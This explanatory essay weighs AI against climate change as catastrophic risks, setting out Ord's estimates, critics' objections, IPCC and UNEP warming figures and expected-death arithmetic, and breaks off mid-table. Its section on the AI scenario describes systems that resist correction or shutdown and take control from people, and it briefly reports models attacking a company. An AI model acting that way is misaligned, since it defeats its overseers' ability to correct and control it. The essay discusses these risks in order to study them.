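# Ranking AI above climate change as a catastrophic risk: the charge of speculation and the replies

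## What is being ranked, and where the numbers come from

Researchers who study catastrophic risk try to estimate how likely various hazards are to destroy humanity, or damage it beyond repair, within a given period. Their lists usually include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, climate change and artificial intelligence. Several consider AI far more likely than climate change to cause such a catastrophe, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more. Critics object that warming is measurable and already does harm, while an AI catastrophe is so far only a scenario. To judge the ranking, readers need to know what kind of disaster it covers and who made the estimates.

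### Catastrophe, extinction and existential risk

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity. Writers often set the bar at 10 percent, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. Extinction risk is the risk that nobody survives. Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The best-known figures in the dispute come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as Michael Aird notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020). That includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia from which they never escape.

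A hazard can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. Nuclear war is the clearest case. An all-out exchange could kill billions of people, which puts it near the top of any list of global catastrophes. But Ord points out in *The Precipice Revisited*, a later talk, that nobody knows of a scientific pathway by which a war fought with present arsenals would lead to extinction, and nobody has a solid account of how it would end civilisation for good. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) draws the same contrast for climate change. In Ord's view, an extreme disaster, even one with billions of deaths, is possible and probably far more likely than extinction or irreversible collapse. So a person can believe that climate change will kill more people than AI over the next fifty years and still call AI the greater existential risk.

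Ord also dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come much later. If warming this century made a collapse two hundred years later unavoidable, Ord would count it as part of this century's risk. This convention matters most for climate change, because its effects lag so far behind their causes.

### The AI scenario

In the AI scenario, developers build systems that surpass people in the abilities that put humans in charge of the planet, such as planning, invention and organised cooperation. Some of these systems end up with aims that nobody intended. Correction or shutdown would interfere with those aims, so the systems act to prevent it, and they succeed because they outmatch the people trying to correct them. Specialists call this a loss of control. Humanity might then die out, or it might survive with about as much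 say over its future as blackbirds or orangutans, Ord's examples, have over theirs.

### Ord's estimates

*The Precipice* has a table of Ord's best guesses at the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. One of the hazards is "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose aims diverge from those of people.

| Hazard | Estimated chance, next 100 years |
|---|---|
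| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks (nanotechnology, dystopias and others) | 1 in 50 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
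| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All hazards together | 1 in 6 |

AI stands a hundred times higher than climate change and makes up more than half of the total. Ord explained where the AI figure comes from in an interview for the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, which Wiblin, Koehler and Harris published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020). It is the product of two guesses. Ord gave about a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20 percent chance that humanity fails to stay in charge of its future:

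0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 1 in 10.

Someone who accepts only one of those guesses gets a different answer. If the chance of failure is 2 percent rather than 20, for example, the risk falls to 1 in 100, still ten times Ord's figure for climate change.

People often misread the table. For example, when Robert Wiblin introduced it in the interview, he described the numbers as chances of human extinction. Ord replied that they also included an irrevocable collapse of civilisation "or something similar".

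Ord warned that the figures are subjective, and set them apart in the book from numbers that scientists can stand behind, such as astronomers' estimates of how often a ten-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth. The evidence in the chapters does not compel a reader to accept them. Ord published them anyway because words like "serious" or "severe" could describe a one-in-a-million risk as easily as a much larger one, and it seemed almost irresponsible to write a book on the subject without telling readers which was meant. The figures are meant to show the right order of magnitude, and each could easily be three times too high or too low.

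That margin, if correct, doesn't change the ranking. With the AI estimate divided by three and the climate estimate multiplied by three, the AI risk is still about eleven times higher. But Aird questions the margin in a commentary, arguing that even someone who has spent years researching a subject like this may be unsure of the order of magnitude. If the AI estimate were ten times too high and the climate estimate ten times too low, the two risks would be equal.

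Aird also found it unclear what the AI figure covers. Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control, but he mentions people gradually handing over more power to machines and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems. If his 1 in 10 estimate leaves these out, his total for AI should be higher.

The climate figure counts only the catastrophes that climate change causes directly. Warming could also make other disasters more likely by raising international tension or drawing effort away from other dangers. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord guessed very roughly that this indirect effect adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point of existential risk over the century. The upper end is ten times the direct figure and a tenth of the figure for AI.

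All of these estimates account for people's efforts to reduce the risks. Ord expected warning signs and near misses to prompt a response, above all in AI and biotechnology. If humanity kept mostly ignoring the dangers, Ord would put the total risk at about 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 6. Ord has since judged that the existential risk from climate change has fallen.

### Earlier estimates

This ranking predates Ord's book. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, the median estimate of the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. Aird's (2020) public database of such estimates lists no climate figure from that survey, so it offers no direct comparison between the two risks.

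In February 2015, the Global Challenges Foundation published Pamlin and Armstrong's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. The foundation described its main concerns as climate change, other environmental damage and political violence, so it was not an AI lobby. Dennis Pamlin ran its work on global risks, and Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the chapter on the twelve hazards, was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They focused on what they called "infinite impact", in which civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers, or all human life ends. This is close to Ord's existential catastrophe. According to Aird's database, they put the chance of infinite impact in the next hundred years at 0.01 percent for climate change and between 0 and 10 percent for AI.

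AI is a thousand times the greater risk at the top of that range and the smaller risk at the bottom. Pamlin and Armstrong called the numbers placeholder estimates, meant for later work to refine through methods such as structured questioning of experts. They also thought that none of the twelve hazards was likely to lead directly to an infinite impact. They were concerned instead about a shock large enough to destabilize social and ecological systems, after which one failure could cause the next.

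The 2015 and 2020 figures agree, but they shouldn't be counted as two independent findings, because Ord worked at the same institute as Armstrong and is among the contributors whom Pamlin and Armstrong thank. Aird warns that the whole database has this problem, because many of the people in it had probably seen one another's estimates or talked with one another at length.

They still disagreed widely. James Fodor, in a 2020 reply to Ord, put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05 percent, half of Ord's figure for climate change. Fodor considered only one route to disaster and asked readers not to take the number very seriously. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave 50 percent. The climate entries run from Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.01 percent to about 2 percent, the top of a range Aird worked out from Roman Duda's 2016 article for 80,000 Hours. Most of the AI estimates are higher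 than most of the climate estimates, but the ranges overlap. Surveys and forecasting tournaments have since put similar questions to larger groups.

### What the IPCC estimates

Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change is as personal a judgement as his 1 in 10 for AI. No scientific body supplied it, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which might seem the natural source. The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization founded the IPCC in 1988. It does no research of its own. Its reports, written by working scientists, set out what the published literature supports about the climate, the effects of warming and ways to limit it. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The IPCC finished its sixth round of assessment in 2023 and is working on the seventh.

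IPCC authors use two scales to describe their findings, confidence and likelihood. Confidence runs in five steps from very low to very high and depends on the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities. "Very likely" means at least 90 percent, "likely" at least 66 percent, "unlikely" at most 33 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1 percent. Authors use these terms when the evidence lets them estimate an outcome's probability, and many findings carry only a confidence level. In 2021, the IPCC said it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It gave that finding low confidence because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets break up.

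The IPCC's sixth assessment gives no probability of human extinction. Its likelihood scale would also be too coarse to separate Ord's estimates of 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids, since both would be rated "exceptionally unlikely".

What the IPCC does estimate, in detail, is how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The usual measure is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. If nothing else changed, a doubling would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds change as well. These feedbacks push the figure up and make it hard to pin down. To a good approximation each further doubling adds the same amount again, so that

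eventual warming ≈ S × log₂(C / C₀),

where S is the climate sensitivity, C the concentration of carbon dioxide and C₀ its pre-industrial level.

The accepted range for S hardly changed for forty years. When Ord was writing *The Precipice*, the IPCC considered a value between 1.5°C and 4.5°C likely. Ord read this as a two-thirds chance that S was in this range and about a 1 in 6 chance that it was higher. Much of the existential risk Ord saw in climate change came from the possibility of a higher value, because the same emissions would then cause far more warming than expected. In its sixth assessment, the IPCC narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C and put the chance of a value below 5°C at 95 percent.

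### Where warming is heading

How hot the planet gets also depends on how much people emit. Each year, the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) Emissions Gap Report compares governments' promises with what they are doing. The latest was published on 21 October 2026. Under current policies, warming could reach 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 and would keep rising afterwards, according to The Brussels Times' *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (2026). The figure is 2.6°C if countries carry out their national pledges in full, and 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives the same 2.8°C and 2.6°C.

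These temperature projections do not estimate how many people the warming would kill. They are also not a worst case, because the same emissions would cause more warming if the climate is more sensitive than expected. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist at Imperial College London who contributed to the UNEP report, blames the worsening since last year's edition mainly on policy reversals in the United States. Rogelj (2026) also describes the current-policy projection as warming that stays below 2.8°C, which makes it closer to an upper limit than a central estimate.

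UNEP has given up on holding warming to 1.5°C throughout the century, the more ambitious of the two goals in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Its summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), describes the lowest path still available, which has a 66 percent chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about an even chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. Countries would have to cut their emissions to 45 percent below the 2025 level by 2035 to follow it. Their new pledges, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent. Emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as the year before, and every five years at this rate adds around 0.1°C to peak warming.

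## The charge: speculation is ranked above evidence

Critics argue that people who rank AI far above climate change put speculation about the future ahead of a disaster that is already under way. Their argument starts from how the estimates are made. UNEP bases its warming projections on emissions that countries count and on a climate response that scientists have studied for decades, while Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI comes from multiplying two guesses.

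### The argument

The critics' case has four steps:

1. The better the evidence for a danger, the stronger its claim on money and attention.
2. Climate change already kills and impoverishes people, and thousands of scientists have documented how.
3. No AI system has ever taken control from humanity, and nobody can show how one would.
4. Analysts who rank AI first therefore hold it to a lower standard of proof than climate change.

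The first step needs a defence, because a danger can be serious before anyone has good evidence of it. Critics reply that without some such rule, almost any scenario can win. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives an example of the usual reasoning. Suppose that researchers could lower the chance of extinction by AI by 0.1 percentage points. The expected number of lives saved is that change multiplied by the number of people alive:

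0.001 × 8.2 billion ≈ 8.2 million.

The figure of eight million lives comes from multiplying the world's population by 0.001, so if that probability is invented, the figure is too. Unless something limits the probabilities people may use, even a far-fetched scenario that threatens everyone can outrank a real one. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024), who work on existential risks themselves, list this kind of calculation among the field's methods that they find hard to justify. They say the field has yet to settle how to compare hazards that differ greatly in evidence and plausibility.

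Hardly anyone in this dispute denies the second step. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former supporter of the field and now one of its fiercest critics, lists the harms of warming in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021): lethal heatwaves, megadroughts, famines, mass migration, disease outbreaks and war. Some critics add that extinction is the wrong test. After Bill Gates published a memo that seemed to play down the climate crisis, McCormick (2025), in *How Much Suffering Can COP30 Prevent?*, objected that the test should be how many people die or end up destitute, not whether the species survives. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, calls the stress on existential dangers "theoretically unjustified and morally damaging". Someone who agrees could accept every number in Ord's table and still refuse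 to set priorities by it.

Ord's treatment of nuclear war gives the fourth step some support. Nobody has demonstrated a pathway to extinction from either present AI or present nuclear arsenals, yet Ord rates the risk from AI a hundred times higher. Ord could answer that physicists can study existing weapons, while the AI in question has not been built yet. A critic would object to ranking AI higher when the systems that supposedly pose the risk cannot yet be studied.

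People who make this charge disagree about where the ranking goes wrong. Some say the AI probabilities have no foundation, some say the climate probabilities are too low, and some say the analysts' background and funding explain the result. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a critic can hold one without the others.

### Are the AI probabilities unfounded?

In the November 2026 paper *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, six philosophers and computer scientists, including Hattiangadi and Dubhashi, argue that the case for a significant risk from AI depends on the expectation that companies will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They call this expectation baseless.

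Their main target is a paper by Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Chan's group predicts that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, followed by an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI doing AI research. Hattiangadi and colleagues object that the paper does not specify rigorously what would have to improve for this to happen. Progress could stall on model design, hardware, data or training environments, or it could require a breakthrough in cognitive science that nobody has made. They argue that since no one has a roadmap to AGI, the prediction relies on AI systems finding one themselves, and that the ability to write and debug code is poor evidence that they will. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face does not change their view, and they hold OpenAI fully responsible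 for it. They conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse must be minuscule.

The conclusion is much stronger than the argument supports. If nobody has a roadmap, nobody can be confident about whether AGI will arrive by 2028. Hattiangadi and colleagues call the claim that it is close "highly uncertain", and people who are highly uncertain about something don't usually put its probability near zero. They also ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than people when people don't know how to. But chess programs have long beaten the people who wrote them, so a machine can exceed its builders' abilities.

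There is also a mismatch of dates. The warnings that Hattiangadi and colleagues attack concern the end of this decade, while Ord's estimate covers a century. For the AI risk to fall to Ord's figure for climate change, his 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity would have to drop to half of one percent, with his other guess unchanged:

0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

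Doubts about 2028 are far from enough to reverse Ord's ranking. To reverse it on these grounds, a critic has to argue that such AI is very unlikely to arrive within a hundred years, or that people would almost certainly stay in charge of it.

Other critics object to the way people describe the danger. Summarising a review of the literature on out-of-control AI, Human-IST (2026), a research institute at the University of Fribourg, reported that a significant portion of the authors favoured alarmist stories that treat AI systems as if they were people, and that some credited the systems with consciousness or sentience. The complaint is fair against those authors but weaker against the scenario itself, which requires a system that pursues a goal and gets round obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. The science writer Adam Becker criticises the whole outlook in *More Everything Forever*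 (2025). He groups superintelligence with space empires and digital immortality as Silicon Valley fantasies that believers mistake for forecasts.

### Are the climate probabilities too low?

In *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Torres (2022) complained that longtermists, who hold that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, leave readers with "a rosy picture of the climate crisis". A prime example was *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill, whose attitude to climate change Torres called "insouciant". *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022) reproduces the passage containing that criticism.

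MacAskill's best guess was that farming would still be possible after 15°C of warming, because the heat would stay below the lethal limit for crops in most regions. A reader commenting on Torres's article pointed out that although crops such as maize and rice die at around 45–47°C, temperatures of around 30–34°C at flowering time can already destroy nearly the whole yield. This is a serious objection to MacAskill's guess, but it does not by itself give a probability of extinction.

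The word "rosy" is harder to defend. Another reader checked the sources Torres had cited. In one, 80,000 Hours warned that climate change could destabilise society, destroy ecosystems and put millions of people into poverty. In another, the researcher John Halstead called climate change one of the most important problems in the world, but thought engineered viruses, advanced AI and nuclear war more pressing because so few people work on them. Halstead's reason concerns where an extra researcher or dollar would do the most good, so it could lead someone to put AI first even if the two dangers were equally likely.

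Some longtermists share part of Torres's worry. *Longtermists should take climate change very seriously*, an essay from that community, points to lasting damage that warming could do to human survival, in both runaway scenarios and the most likely ones. Kemp has argued separately that researchers neglect extreme warming. Hattiangadi and colleagues call climate change an existential risk and say the AI race is making it worse. They expect AI's energy demand to reach 3 percent of global consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the increase. If they are right, the two risks are not fully separate, because building AI adds to warming.

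Still, Ord's climate estimate would have to rise a hundredfold to equal his estimate for AI, and even the highest climate estimate in Aird's database is well below that. Reversing the order would therefore take a much lower estimate for AI as well as a higher one for climate.

Critics who dismiss the AI scenario because nobody can trace the path to extinction must be ready to trace one for climate change. Hattiangadi and colleagues cite the UN projection of up to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, which is evidence about temperature but doesn't establish whether warming of that size could end humanity.

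### Do the analysts' interests explain the ranking?

In the Current Affairs essay, Torres asks why Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds research on existential risk, does not consider climate change an existential risk. Torres remarks that cynical readers might suspect Tallinn's wealth has something to do with it. Becker similarly thinks that visions of superintelligence suit technology billionaires, who can present their own projects as saving humanity while current problems go unaddressed.

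Cremer and Kemp explain more carefully how background could shape results. Philanthropists have given hundreds of millions of dollars to research on existential risk. Billionaires and millionaires provide a disproportionate share of the support, and they often also hold advisory positions. Most of the researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. The dominant school, which Cremer and Kemp call the "techno-utopian approach", combines three beliefs that few people share: that humans should develop into something better, that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly.

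These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under the school's original definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches the highest level of technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress would then fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. By this standard, a climate disaster from which people recover counts for little, however many it kills.

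The standard reply is that the origin of a belief does not determine whether it is true. A drug company may pay for a trial because it hopes to sell the drug, but the drug may still work, and doctors look at the trial to find out. Likewise, Tallinn's wealth has no bearing on whether people could control a system more capable than themselves. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a reply to Torres, urges both sides to separate their disagreements about values, facts and the meaning of words, which debates over climate change tend to mix.

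The reply works better for arguments than for bare numbers, because anyone can check an argument whatever its author's motives. Ord's estimates are personal judgements, so a reader who adopts them is trusting him. It is therefore reasonable to ask who he is, who pays for the work and whether the people who agree with him have all learned from one another. A bad answer is a reason to give his estimates less weight, but it does not show that the true probability is lower.

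Cremer and Kemp accept this, writing that whether a view is representative has no bearing on whether it is right. They object to a small and unusual group having so much influence over decisions that affect everyone, particularly when the moral questions are unsettled. That objection would stand even if Ord's table were correct.

There is also some evidence against the idea that the pessimists simply have stranger values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of what causes what. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can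 do now, but they disagree about matters such as how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. However, the study covered only the reasons people give in public, and people's interests may influence them without appearing in those reasons.

### The shift of attention in autumn 2026

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement does not mention climate change, but the risks it names are only examples, so it does not deny that climate change belongs on the list. Still, Ord's estimates do not explain the omission, because they rate nuclear war and climate change as equal risks.

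The American public saw things differently that year. When the polling firm YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55 percent chose nuclear war, 38 percent climate change and about 17 percent AI (Rethink Priorities, 2024).

By the autumn of 2026, AI had become a more fashionable fear than climate change. The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), published on 4 September, complained that the British press had run 156 articles on hosepipe bans over a weekend when it gave only a few paragraphs to a drone that chose its own target in Ukraine. Within days, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety, and a wave of warnings about extinction followed. Chico Harlan's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), published in The Star on 12 October, described both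 as frightening dangers made by humans and said that AI had raced to the front of the global conversation.

Gowers described his own experience of the change four days later. Climate change had been his "anxiety of choice" until recently. He then agreed to advise a new institute on the mathematics of AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. When he began to read, he found that specialists had long ago answered his old arguments against the danger. He is now considering a question he had avoided, but he remains very uncertain and says he is not trying to win anyone over to a particular position.

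The same month, a commission of the medical journal The Lancet published a list of 17 threats to health this century. Despite its title, *AI Leads List Of Threats To End Humanity By 2100* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that climate change, armed conflict and pandemics head the list. The commission did single out two threats as extinction risks within 75 years, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, including for bioweapons. It sees climate breakdown as an extinction risk only in later centuries, according to Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*. So the commission put AI ahead of climate change as a threat to survival this century, but not as a threat to health. However, the AI danger it named is malicious use, while most of Ord's figure comes from loss of control.

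Environmentalists reacted in different ways. *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE* (Prideaux, 2026) describes friends gathered around a phone, excited by a meme that gave AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, while floods in Nepal had already dropped out of the news. In *A human environmentalism*, the veteran climate campaigner Bill McKibben (2026) still calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" the world has faced, but he takes the extinction warnings seriously and counts them among the good reasons to shut AI down.

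### Do fears of AI crowd out other concerns?

Prideaux's complaint assumes that worry is limited, so more worry about AI leaves less for the climate. People first used this argument to defend attention to the harms AI already causes. In 2023, Nature's editors urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on risk assessment, quotes and disputes this demand.

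Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms or five about its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

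The extinction stories made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The stories did not consistently lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, the stories cut the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But after correction for the number of tests, this drop fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

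This is good evidence that people do not simply trade one kind of worry about AI for another, but it does not show whether worry about AI displaces worry about climate change, because the present harms in the study were all harms from AI. Hoes and Gilardi list "importance of other societal issues" among the 19 outcomes they measured, but their article gives no result for it and does not name climate change as one of those issues. They left the question out of the third experiment. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than two months of front pages.

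A survey of individuals also cannot show what happens to budgets and laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, makes this point about the experiments and leaves open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that such talk drives investment in AI and finds a simpler explanation for why the two might rise together: ChatGPT attracted the investors, and the faster development that followed gave people more reason to worry.

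## The defence: evidence of harm is not evidence of extinction

Defenders of the ranking accept most of what the critics say about the harm warming does. 80,000 Hours' *Climate change*, a guide for people choosing a career, calls warming "hugely destructive". The two sides disagree about what this harm proves. A hazard that can kill millions of people may be unable to kill everyone, so even a long record of deaths may be weak evidence that humanity is at risk of extinction.

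### The defenders' estimates

In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill considers warming of 7 to 10°C (quoted in Schliesser, 2022, *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*). He admits that nobody knows what such a world would be like, because most research deals with warming of less than 5°C. He expects severe heat stress and drought in poor farming countries in the tropics, which he calls "a colossal injustice". But he thinks richer countries could adapt, temperate regions would suffer less, and land that is now frozen would become available. He therefore finds it hard to see how even this much warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation.

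The word "directly" leaves open the risk from wars and other knock-on effects. *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead, 2023), a report written as research for MacAskill's book, estimates both the direct and indirect risks. Halstead built several models of the direct risk of extinction and struggled to get an answer above 1 in 100,000, over all time rather than one century. His best guess for the indirect risk of an existential catastrophe was also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. 80,000 Hours puts the direct risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000,000 and the indirect risk at about 1 in 10,000.

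Ord's estimate of the direct risk, 1 in 1,000, is a thousand times the 80,000 Hours figure. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since Ord also counts a collapse from which people never recover. Most of the rest seems to come from how much each allows for the unknown. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he knew of no effect of warming that could plausibly end humanity, and that his estimate mainly covers mechanisms nobody has thought of. His example was nuclear winter, a danger scientists did not identify until 1982 and 1983, although the atomic bomb dates from 1945.

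So Ord puts the climate risk above zero even though no pathway is known, which partly answers the charge that he holds climate change to a stricter standard than AI. This does not explain why the risk should be 1 in 1,000 for climate change, where the pathway is unknown, and 1 in 10 for AI, where it is partly described.

### What floods and heat deaths are evidence for

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the defenders' distinction exact. Let H be the hypothesis that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe this century, and E the floods and heat deaths that people have already seen. Then

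odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

P(E | H) is the chance of seeing this evidence if H is true, and P(E | not H) is the chance of seeing it if H is false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. When it is close to 1, the evidence hardly changes the odds of H, however terrible the events are.

Suppose someone starts with Ord's 0.1 percent. Suppose also, with numbers invented for the example, that harm on the present scale had a 60 percent chance of occurring if humanity is heading for a climate catastrophe of this kind and a 50 percent chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. A probability of 0.1 percent means odds of 1 to 999, so the new odds are

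(1 / 999) × 1.2 ≈ 0.0012,

or a probability of about 0.12 percent. The floods and heat deaths are certain, and they have raised the chance of catastrophe by a fiftieth of a percentage point. To reach Ord's 10 percent for AI, the same person would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111.

A critic could reply that there have been thousands of disasters, and that small increases in probability add up. If the disasters were independent pieces of evidence, 26 of them, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise the probability above 10 percent. But they aren't independent, because they have a common cause. Anyone who already knows that the planet is warming and that heat kills should expect more deadly heatwaves on either hypothesis, so the next one adds very little evidence.

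The ratio of 1.2 is still a judgement. A reader who thinks civilisations break down when disasters like these accumulate might choose a ratio of 10, which would raise the probability to about 1 percent. Surprises would also count for more than expected harms. According to WHO's *Climate change is a growing health emergency, Lancet Countdown warns* (2026), heat-related deaths, drought and other climate risks are growing faster than they were a decade ago. Since warming has continued, some acceleration was likely under either hypothesis. A sudden rise in temperature that no climate model had predicted would be much stronger evidence.

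### How better evidence can lower a risk

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explains why a danger can become less worrying as scientists understand it better. Most of the existential risk from climate change lies in extreme scenarios, so research that rules some of them out lowers the estimated risk, even if it confirms that the likely outcomes are bad.

Two such changes have occurred. Scientists have narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, and expected emissions have fallen. Many of the direst predictions assumed RCP 8.5, the highest of four standard emissions pathways, but Ord judges that the world is now heading somewhere between the two lowest. In his view, climate policy and cleaner technology reduced the risk by bringing emissions below their earlier course, while research on sensitivity showed that the risk had been smaller than scientists feared.

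Halstead gives figures that show how large the effect could be. The chance of 6°C of warming under current policy once seemed to be above 10 percent and now seems to be well below 1 percent. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord said that nobody could be more than about 99 percent sure of humanity surviving a very severe warming event. If 6°C counts as very severe, and if only warming on that scale threatens humanity, then the old and new risks are roughly

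0.10 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000.

Ord did not derive his estimate this way, and the calculation leaves out the possibility of catastrophe at lower temperatures. But it shows how a well-studied danger can become less likely to end humanity even as it kills more people each year.

No comparable research has narrowed the range for AI. A critic may find it perverse to rank a hazard lower because scientists have studied it well. The defenders can answer that they would have had to raise their estimates if the research had found a high climate sensitivity.

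### How the order depends on what is counted

Climate change has already caused far more deaths than anyone has attributed to AI. Grist's *Climate change has killed 4 million people since 2000* reports an estimate by the health researcher Colin Carlson, who reached the figure of roughly 4 million by extending a method from the early 2000s. The article calls the figure an underestimate. The evidence behind such totals is uneven. *Health losses attributed to anthropogenic climate change* (Carlson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) found that most studies deal with heat and extreme weather, and that a disproportionate share of them cover rich countries. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Annual heat-related deaths surge to 546 000 in the last decade* (2025) gives a larger toll, but heat killed people before the planet warmed, so climate change cannot be responsible for all of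 those deaths.

Expected deaths are harder to compare because they depend on forecasts. For climate change, *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) is a common source. It adds deaths from heat and cold to a standard economic model of warming. Its central estimate is 83 million extra deaths between 2020 and 2100 if warming reaches 4.1°C, and 9 million if it stops at 2.4°C. The number rises steeply because each further degree kills more people than the one before.

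For AI, Halstead cites a 2017 survey of hundreds of leading researchers, whose median answers implied about a 4 percent chance that AI causes human extinction before the end of the century. With today's population, that gives 0.04 × 8.2 billion, or 328 million expected deaths. This figure averages a 4 percent chance that everyone dies and a 96 percent chance that no such extinction occurs, so it is not a forecast that about 328 million people will die.

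| What is counted | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths so far | About 4 million since 2000 | Nothing comparable |
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 9 million at 2.4°C, 83 million at 4.1°C | 328 million, if the chance of extinction is 4 percent |
| Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years (Ord) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

Someone who ranks hazards by the harm they have already caused should put climate change first, and someone who ranks them by Ord's estimates should put AI first. Neither is wrong about the facts. The facts could settle the order only in the middle row, where it depends entirely on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

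### The break-even probability

How likely would extinction by AI have to be for its expected deaths to equal those from climate change? Let p be that probability, and count only the people alive when the disaster strikes, with today's population standing in for theirs. With Bressler's higher figure,

p × 8.2 billion = 83 million, so p ≈ 0.01, or 1 percent.

Other projections give other thresholds:

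| Assumed deaths from climate change | Break-even chance of extinction by AI |
|---|---|
| 9 million (2.4°C by 2100) | 0.1 percent |
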